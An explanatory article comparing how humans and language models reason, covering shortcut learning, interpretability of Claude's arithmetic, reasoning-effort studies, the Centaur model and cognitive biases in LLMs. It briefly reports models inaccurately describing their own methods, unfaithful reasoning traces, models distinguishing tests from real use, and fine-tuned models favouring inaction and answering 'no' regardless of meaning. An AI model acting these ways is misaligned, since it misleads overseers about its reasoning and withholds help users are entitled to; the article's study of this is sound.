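# Do humans and AI systems think alike? Compatible thought, mutual understanding and the imitation of human biases

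## What would it mean for humans and AI systems to think alike?

People and AI systems often give the same answer to the same question. They may still reach it by different steps, use different concepts and make mistakes in different places. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers compare human and AI thinking partly to learn how AI systems work, since engineers didn't write their procedures by hand, and partly because people now have to decide how much to rely on them. Most of this research concerns large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some older evidence comes from systems that classify images or play games.

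### How language models come about

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to improve later outputs. The network's skills emerge from this process, as do its representations, the internal patterns it uses to encode things and concepts.

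The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they train the network on a vast body of mostly human text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant.

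Post-training turns it into one. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward depends on human judgments of the output, but for mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Pre-training pulls a model towards the way people write, whereas an automatic check rewards any route to the right answer, whether or not a person would have taken it.

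Many current models also write a reasoning trace, a text that works through the problem before the answer is given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a model that writes a trace with one that doesn't, using a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. The model without a trace answered "sugar cube". The reasoning model tried out a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The trace looks like a person thinking aloud, but it may or may not be faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not by itself require its trace to be faithful.

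Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and limits its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the opposite, misalignment, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that whose intentions count depends on the context. Both definitions concern behaviour, so a system could be aligned even if it reasoned in ways no person would. Reasoning exactly like a person would not guarantee alignment either, since people also act against others' intentions and values.

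### Four kinds of likeness

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the levels with bird flight. The aerodynamic problem of flight belongs to the computational level, the different ways species flap and soar belong to the algorithmic level, and muscles, bones and feathers belong to the implementation level.

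Developers choose the problem a language model is trained to solve, which is predicting the next token. That alone can explain some odd behaviour. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, whereas a person who can count to 30 has no such trouble with 29. The gap presumably arises because the number 30 is more common in written text.

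"Thinking alike" can refer to several points in Marr's scheme, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

| Sense of "thinking alike" | What the two thinkers share | Place in Marr's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | The output they give for each input | Computational level, taken as input–output behaviour |
| Same errors | The cases they get wrong, and how | Visible in behaviour, but evidence about the algorithmic level |
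| Same representations | How they encode things and concepts | Algorithmic level |
| Same procedure | The steps from question to answer | Algorithmic level |

Definitions of Marr's computational level differ slightly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, equates it with the mapping from input to output. Ku and colleagues emphasize the problem that shaped the system. On their reading, a person and a language model can give the same answer to every question in a test and still differ at the computational level, because predicting text shaped the model and a human life shaped the person.

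The algorithmic level has two rows because two systems can share representations but use different procedures, just as two drivers with the same map may take different routes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) likewise separates the study of what a neural network encodes from the study of the algorithm it runs. The implementation level has no row because brains and computer chips plainly differ there. Researchers still take measurements at that level, for instance when they look for representations in a network's internal activity.

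Two systems can give the same answers without using the same procedure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort any list into the same order by different steps. Errors are more informative, because two systems that use the same strategy should find the same cases hard. Unrelated errors are therefore evidence against a shared strategy, but shared errors do not establish one, because different strategies can also produce the same errors. People also make some mistakes that have little to do with strategy, for example when they are tired.

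### Two doctors and a scanner

Suppose two doctors, Adams and Brandt, look at the same 100 scans, half of them from patients with cancer, and give the same verdict on 95. Adams judges by the shape of the lesion, while Brandt, perhaps without realizing it, goes by a small mark in the corner of the image. One scanner leaves this mark, and the hospital sends most patients with suspected cancer to that scanner. Adams is right on 97 scans and Brandt on 98, and they are never wrong on the same scan.

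Agreement on 95 scans sounds impressive, but it is about what two accurate doctors would reach if their errors had nothing to do with each other. Geirhos and colleagues calculate the agreement expected by chance from the two accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

For Adams and Brandt this comes to 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02, or about 0.951. The observed figure is 0.95. To measure what remains once chance is gone, Geirhos and colleagues use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

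κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. Adams and Brandt score just below 0. Now change the story so that Adams is right on 93 scans and Brandt on 92, and both are wrong on the same five. They again agree on 95, but κ is about 0.64. The headline figure is identical and the likeness in errors is quite different. (Five errors are also too few to prove much. The method needs cases hard enough that both parties fail reasonably often.)

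In the original story, then, the doctors share answers but not errors or a procedure. It is harder to tell whether they share representations, because Brandt may know very well what a malignant lesion looks like, and could perhaps draw one, without using that knowledge to reach a verdict.

At a new hospital, the scanners leave no mark. Brandt calls all 100 patients healthy and misses all 50 cancers. Adams again makes three errors, missing two cancers and raising one false alarm. The two doctors now agree on only 51 of the 100 scans, so even their answers are no longer similar. The earlier similarity depended on how the first hospital assigned patients to scanners.

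Something close to this has happened with real networks. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They scored each network by the probability that it would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both sources scored 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

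Much of the pooled score of 0.931 seems to have come from telling hospitals apart, which helps explain the fall. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-ray, scored 0.861, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. When the pneumonia network was tested on each of the two training hospitals separately, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Performance held up in Indiana when the rates were equal. A tenfold difference raised the score at the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

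Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it remains a concern for networks newer than those of 2018. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that medical models may rely on cues such as hospital-specific markers and scanner artefacts instead of signs of disease.

A shortcut can even score higher on the original test. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and is right on 83% of a test. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and is right on 76%. Only EQUATION can answer for a time that is not in the table. Someone who equates understanding with test scores will favour LOOK-UP, while someone who looks for the right internal structure will favour EQUATION. Chen and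 colleagues do not take a side, but they insist that anyone making claims about a system's understanding say whether performance *is* the understanding or only evidence for it. The same requirement applies to claims that humans and AI systems think alike.

### Errors with a direction

Psychologists use the term "cognitive bias" for a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect it. The resulting errors lean in one direction instead of being scattered.

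The classic case is the Linda problem from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When 142 undergraduates were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of B alone.

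Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people answering by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the description more like her, even though fewer women fit it. When they showed another group an argument from resemblance and an argument from set inclusion, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. The error rate fell to 56% when students chose which statement to bet on, and to 36% among graduate students with several statistics courses who rated each statement on a scale.

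Critics have questioned whether this is an error, since "probable" has looser meanings in everyday speech than in mathematics. Tversky and Kahneman partly answered this objection with an experiment that never used the word. They offered students a cash prize if the sequence of die rolls they picked came up. Still, 65% chose a longer sequence that contained one of the shorter options, and so could not be more likely than it. The wording may explain some of the Linda result, but it does not explain the dice result.

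A bias profile records which biases a person or system shows, how strongly and in which direction. Comparing profiles is coarser than comparing thinkers with κ, because two thinkers can be biased in the same direction on average and still get different items wrong. Language models also have bias profiles. For example, GPT-4's probability judgments broke the rules of probability in ways that Ku and colleagues describe as similar to people's.

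### Compatible without being alike

For many purposes, it is enough for a person and an AI system to be compatible, even if they don't think alike. They are compatible on a given task to the extent that each can predict, interpret and correct the other. Prediction is foreseeing what the other will do in a new case, including where it will fail. Chen and colleagues discuss the view of philosophers who tie understanding to "what if things had been different?" questions, which involve much the same ability. Interpretation is working out what the other's answer or explanation means. Correction is spotting the other's mistake and getting the other to change course.

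Adams and Brandt could be compatible without either of them changing how they read a scan. If Adams learned about the mark, she could treat Brandt's verdicts as evidence of which scanner took the picture, and she could warn him before he moved to another hospital. Brandt would need to understand lesions well enough to follow her objections and raise his own. Compatibility comes in degrees, and it can be greater in one direction than the other.

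Thinking alike does not guarantee that two parties can correct each other. Two doctors with the same blind spot can predict each other very well, but neither will catch the other's mistakes. In the original story, a third doctor who reviewed only the five disputed scans would find all five errors. If both doctors made the same five errors, they would agree on those scans and the mistakes would go unnoticed. A difference in thinking can therefore be worth keeping, provided the parties can understand it.

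Whether humans and AI systems think alike matters both in ordinary conversation and in the control of powerful systems. A user and an assistant may use the same word for different concepts and only find out after the work is done. Trust built on agreement in familiar cases can carry over to cases where the agreement no longer holds. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, makes this worse, and Zech and colleagues warned that clinicians could overrate a network in this way. People who share work with an AI need to know which parts to check. Safety testing has a similar problem, because developers observe a model in tests and then release it into other settings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Correction is also getting harder. Leading developers increasingly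 use AI to oversee other AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that human operators may struggle to understand the oversight itself.

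## Do AI systems reach their answers the way people do?

AI systems probably reach their answers differently from people, because they work under different limits, and a procedure that suits one set of limits may be pointless under the other. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, works slowly, forgets, and learned much of what they know by living in a body among other people. A language model takes in thousands of words at a time, performs billions of calculations for each word it writes, and learned mostly from text.

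Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) made an early version of this argument in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*. They estimate the capacity of human working memory at roughly 10 to 50 bits per second and note that people need their full attention for most reading and calculation. In their account, the nervous system evolved over more than a billion years for perception, movement and survival, while abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old and relies on those older neural mechanisms. The older mechanisms exaggerate contrasts and link things that occur together, which helps an animal find food but distorts judgments of probability. Because digital systems have a completely different "operating system", Korteling and colleagues expected them to resemble human reasoners only superficially.

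The argument predates ChatGPT, and it fits language models less well than it fits a chess program or a calculator. Like the brain, a language model is a network that learns by association, and it learns from what people wrote. Different hardware can also run the same procedure. For example, a child with a pencil can add a column of figures by carrying the 1, and a computer can be programmed to do the same.

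After reviewing 363 articles, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion in *Shared Minds*. They think sceptics compare AI with an idealised human who reasons by logic. They argue that real people mostly recognise patterns and approximate, as AI systems do, and that both are prone to bias, distorted memories and decisions they can't properly explain. They accept that people and AI systems still differ in embodiment, intentionality (roughly, having thoughts that are about something) and conscious experience.

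The review is a useful corrective, but it was written to support the case that the two kinds of mind are very much alike, and "statistical approximation" can describe many different procedures. A weather forecaster and an insurance actuary both approximate statistically, but neither could do the other's job by following their own steps. Finding out whether two procedures match requires looking at particular problems.

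### Inside one sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, the researchers' employer. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce the first one's internal activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning. One might respond to Texas, another to words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them.

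For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. They dropped the weak links and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed Claude's internal activity. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

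They applied the method to a model that had to answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, and found two paths running in parallel.

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Its features responded to something near 36 plus something near 60, and they activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path worked out the last digit. Its features responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and they activated a feature for sums ending in 5.
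3. The two results combined. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 leads to the right answer when the next candidates are 85 and 105. The second path works like the table of one-digit sums that many people have memorised. But the method taught at school goes from right to left and carries a 1 from the ones to the tens, and no such step appeared in the diagram.

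When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. But when they traced the sum again within this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write, but had to develop its own internal method of adding because the text it learned from doesn't show one.

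People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why someone would make it. Lindsey and colleagues think something similar happened in Claude, so a mistaken self-report is weak evidence that the model differs from a person.

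The parallel has limits. An adult who has just added two numbers by carrying can usually say so, because they took the steps deliberately and one at a time. A model that writes out a column addition before answering may actually carry the 1 in its written steps, though how faithfully such steps reflect the way it reached its answer is a separate question.

The tracing method also misses a lot. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The replacement model reproduces Claude's activity imperfectly, and it doesn't explain how the network decides which earlier words to draw on. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human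 work.

The evidence that the two paths exist is stronger than the evidence that no part of the model carries digits. The table features turned up in unexpected places, such as references to scientific journals. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the table.

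Elsewhere the steps look more familiar. The researchers expected the model to write a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Instead, after a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A person writing a couplet might well choose the rhyme first too. (The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, which may be a failure of the method or of the planning.)

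The model also uses many of the same features in different languages. When it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the groups that seemed to be shared were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. English is still privileged, with stronger direct links to the output. Overall, the same model can find a state capital using steps a person would recognise, but add two numbers in a way that few people would.

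### Thinking time and token counts

Tracing deals with one prompt at a time. Another approach is to give people and models many problems and see whether the same ones take more work for both. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues did this in 2025 with seven types of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that they timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the reasoning traces instead, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. The problems that took people longer also produced longer traces. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

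*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between the time people spent on problems and the number of tokens used by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that one quantity rises perfectly in line with the other. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 between types. The higher figure is less informative because it compares only seven averages, and almost any solver would spend longer on a grid puzzle than on a simple sum.

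Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that reasoning tokens reflect thinking at all. They varied the length of the reasoning traces written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. In a set of 12 sums, people took longer over two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, while the model used about as many tokens for both. They suspect that models merely reproduce a pattern in their training examples, where harder problems come with longer solutions.

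Hu and Wang tested the same model on a larger set of 168 sums. People were reliably slower when a sum involved a carry, but only if it was written in numerals rather than words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, with longer traces for carries in numerals at all three of its effort settings. A general tendency to write more for harder-looking problems would be unlikely to produce such a specific match. The result doesn't show that models carry internally, since a trace is written working and Claude 3.5 Haiku had no trace.

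Another experiment counts against the explanation that Vankov and colleagues prefer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied six smaller models that had learned to reason by copying traces from DeepSeek-R1. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the match with human time, these models should have it too. Instead, their average correlation with human time fell from 0.53 before the copying to 0.34 after it, compared with 0.64 for R1.

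The copying also raised the six models' average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%, even as their effort became less like people's. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant without R1's training in reasoning, scored 0.56, not far below R1's 0.64, so much of the likeness may come from something simpler, such as harder problems needing more words to work through.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule out one such cause. A model could learn that certain logical forms are hard and write more when it meets one. Arthur therefore used abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of incomplete evidence and have no telltale form. In one of them, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Did Alec jump up in front of everyone, or did his phone ring during a performance? (It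 was the phone.)

Arthur gave 160 such problems to eight models and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. He removed the effect of problem length, since longer problems take longer to read. The remaining correlations between token counts and human time ranged from 0.20 to 0.55, so token counts accounted for 4% to 30% of the remaining variation. DeepSeek-V3, the one model without reasoning training, had the lowest correlation, but the gap between it and R1 was small enough to be due to chance.

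People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models are reasoning about the problems and haven't just memorised the answers. But each problem had two options, so 48.7% is no better than guessing. Some of the official answers may be debatable, in which case people and models would be marked wrong on the same problems even if they reasoned differently.

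Token counts are a rough measure of effort. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found in *Reasoning Theater* that models often keep writing after their internal activity already indicates the final answer. Stopping them at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Token counts also don't show how the extra effort was used. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes an analysis of more than 170,000 traces, which found that open models fell back on simple default strategies as tasks got harder. A person and a model could both slow down on the same problem while the person tries a new approach and the model repeats its usual one.

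The models in these studies are mostly open ones from 2025, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. It is unclear whether the match has grown or shrunk since then. The results for the copied traces suggest that the match depends on how developers train a model as well as how capable it is.

### Predicting people's choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur, on the idea that a model able to predict what people do in almost any experiment might also capture something of how they think. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote the experiments out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice. The training adjusted only a set of added weights, equal to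 0.15% of the original model.

Researchers tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data, scoring it by the probability *p* it gave to the choice each person made. The score is the average of −ln *p*, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56 (about 57%). The improvement is solid but not enormous, and Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

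Centaur also did well in new settings. One experiment in its training data used a story about spaceships looking for treasure, and Centaur could still predict participants' choices when the story was about magic carpets instead. It also outperformed Llama on logic questions based on a law school admission test, although Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was following the tasks at all. They took the four tasks on which it fitted people's behaviour best and altered the text in three ways. The first version removed the instructions but kept the description of what each participant saw and did. The second kept only the list of keys the participant had pressed. The third replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time. They reasoned that a model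 that understood the tasks should do badly on the first two versions and output only J on the third.

Centaur got worse in all three conditions. But it still predicted people better than the specialised models did on all four tasks when it had no instructions or misleading ones, and on two tasks when it had only the list of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses.

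The misleading instruction is the least convincing of the three tests. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the altered text still showed a participant who plainly wasn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor should ignore the instruction. The list of keys is harder to dismiss, because nobody could work out the task from it. Liu and Ding don't reject the general approach, but they want more unusual tests for such models.

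One such test concerned memory, one of the differences that Korteling and colleagues emphasised. In a digit-span task, a person hears or reads a string of digits and repeats it. Most people manage about seven digits, but Vankov and colleagues cite a test in which Centaur repeated 256 perfectly. Science (2025) reported that critics also got superhuman reaction times from Centaur. In the data of Binz and colleagues, Centaur's uncertainty about a choice had tracked how long people took to make it, so this likeness also held in familiar cases and failed outside them.

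### Similar verdicts, different reasons

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, reaches a harsher conclusion about language models in general. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he argues that they only find correlations where people make judgments, and that they can't represent truth at all. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people's justifications referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language.

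In *Decoding AI Judgment*, an earlier part of the same research, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models text from the homepages of 2,302 news outlets. The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. When asked which words on the page had mattered, they often listed politically charged terms such as "deep state" for the unreliable sites. They also misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable ones in the centre or on the left, as one would expect if they were judging partly by vocabulary.

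That pattern of errors is better evidence than the justifications. A justification is a self-report, and Claude's account of its sum and the stocking study both show how little a self-report can reveal about the process behind an answer. A model could use facts about an outlet but write a justification about its tone, or the other way round. The models in the earlier study also saw only a homepage, whereas NewsGuard's staff look at things like correction policies.

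These experiments cannot establish that models do nothing but correlate words, and the findings of Lindsey and colleagues count against that claim. In the Dallas prompt, they found that the model did link "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", as it might if it had only learned that these words occur near each other in text. But it also used a path through Texas, and when they changed the state, the answer changed.

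### What a match can establish

De Varda and colleagues have replied to their critics, and the two sides are closer than they first appear. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda's group defends the match between human time and token counts at the "rational" level, meaning that people and models both spend effort where a problem calls for it, and doesn't claim that they use the same algorithm. Dujmović, one of the critics, argues that a bird and a car both take longer to cover a longer distance, so their performance can be correlated without any shared mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar point about Centaur, describing it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism that could be right or wrong.

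A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, as with the errors that Geirhos and colleagues compared. Centaur can repeat 256 digits, which is enough to show that it doesn't work under the limits of human memory, however well it predicts choices in other tasks.

Two different procedures can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose a person and a model both add 36 and 59 and get 85 instead of 95. The person may have forgotten to carry the 1. The model may have got the last digit right but estimated the sum at 88, which is closer to 85 than to 95. The answer alone doesn't reveal this difference. An answer of 105 would be more informative, because an estimate that is too high can produce it but a forgotten carry can't.

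## Do AI systems make the same errors of judgment as people?

AI systems make some of the same errors of judgment as people and avoid others, and in some tests their answers shift in the opposite direction from people's. This pattern has also changed from one generation of models to the next. Part of the explanation is that biases in people and models have different origins.

### Why people have biases

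Psychologists have several explanations for human biases, and more than one may apply to the same error. The best known is that finding the best answer to an everyday question would often take more time and memory than anyone has, so people use heuristics, quick rules that work well enough most of the time. One such rule is to judge by resemblance, as people do with Linda. Another may cause anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand shifts a later estimate towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. On one account, people start from that number and adjust until the result seems plausible, which saves effort but leaves the estimate too close to the original number.

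Biases can also arise because some errors cost more than others. Suppose that stepping on a snake is 1,000 times as bad as jumping away from a stick. If *p* is the probability that the thing in the grass is a snake, jumping is worth it whenever

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1

This holds for any *p* above about 0.1%, so a hiker who follows the rule may jump at hundreds of sticks for every snake. An experimenter who counts errors would call the hiker biased, although the rule minimizes the expected loss. Some evolutionary psychologists think that natural selection built similarly lopsided rules into human judgment.

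Other biases may appear mainly because experiments pose questions in a form that evolution never prepared people for. Take a test that detects 90% of cases of a disease but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people, and suppose that 1% of people have the disease. Many people who see these percentages greatly overestimate the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. This error is base-rate neglect, a failure to allow for how rare the disease is to begin with. Counts make the answer easier to see. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 990 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results, or 8.3%, come from people who are ill. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites research from 1995 in which people did better with counts than with percentages.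 (Counts also take fewer steps of arithmetic, so the unfamiliar format may not be the whole reason.)

Some causes of bias apply to any learner. Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, point to small datasets and to learning from the results of one's own decisions. Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant may never go back and find out that the meal was unusually bad. A bank's lending program has the same problem if it learns only from the people it lent to.

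### How models acquire biases

Language models have other sources of bias. The text they imitate in pre-training contains the usual human mistakes, but also books and articles that explain those mistakes and give the right answers, so imitation can make a model more or less prone to them. Post-training can then strengthen or weaken a bias. Answers can also depend on details of format that most people would ignore. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

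Early evidence suggested that models had simply picked up human errors. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave an early OpenAI model 12 classic problems from psychology. It answered six correctly and made typically human mistakes on the other six. For instance, it got the Linda problem wrong and gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. One of these asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The right answer is five cents. The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

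Small changes to the problems produced errors that were much less human. When Binz and Schulz wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more than *the bat*, GPT-3 still put the ball at ten cents. In another altered problem, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, and GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training data included the famous versions of the problems. In GPT-3's choices between gambles, they found three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in people.

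*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compared a series of OpenAI models with 455 people, using 150 new problems of the bat-and-ball kind instead of the famous versions.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (its last version) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
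| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Smaller and older models mostly gave confused answers, such as "a lot" to a question about a number of days. Human-like errors therefore appeared only once models could follow the questions, and faded as the models improved further. ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, but that wasn't the main reason for its success. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give only the shortest possible answer, it still got 88% right.

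*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that post-training models to follow instructions often made their biases stronger. It examined three biases. In the decoy effect, an option becomes more attractive when another option that is clearly worse than it is added. The certainty effect is a preference for a guaranteed outcome over a slightly better gamble. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows.

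Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, then tried to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. They took two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had post-trained them on different sets of instructions. They trained each base model on both sets, three times per set with different random starting points, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared pre-training had more similar bias profiles than models that shared instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main source of bias.

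Post-training brought out belief bias in T5 and OLMo, but pre-training appears to have set its direction. On one measure of the bias, scored from −1 to 1 with positive scores being human-like, both base models were close to 0. Their developers' post-training moved T5 to 0.50 and OLMo to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' instruction data, most versions of T5 still scored above zero and most versions of OLMo still scored below it.

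The overall pattern was weak, though. On a measure of how cleanly the profiles fall into groups, where 0 means no separation and 1 is perfect, grouping by pre-training scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. The models are also very small by today's standards, and companies now do far more post-training.

### Advice that favours doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by failing to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found more of this bias in four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, than in people. The researchers gave the models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*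 (Dolan, 2025).

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes questions about helping others, including one about a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

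The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant. Cheung and colleagues took everyday dilemmas from an internet forum and asked about each one in two opposite ways. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

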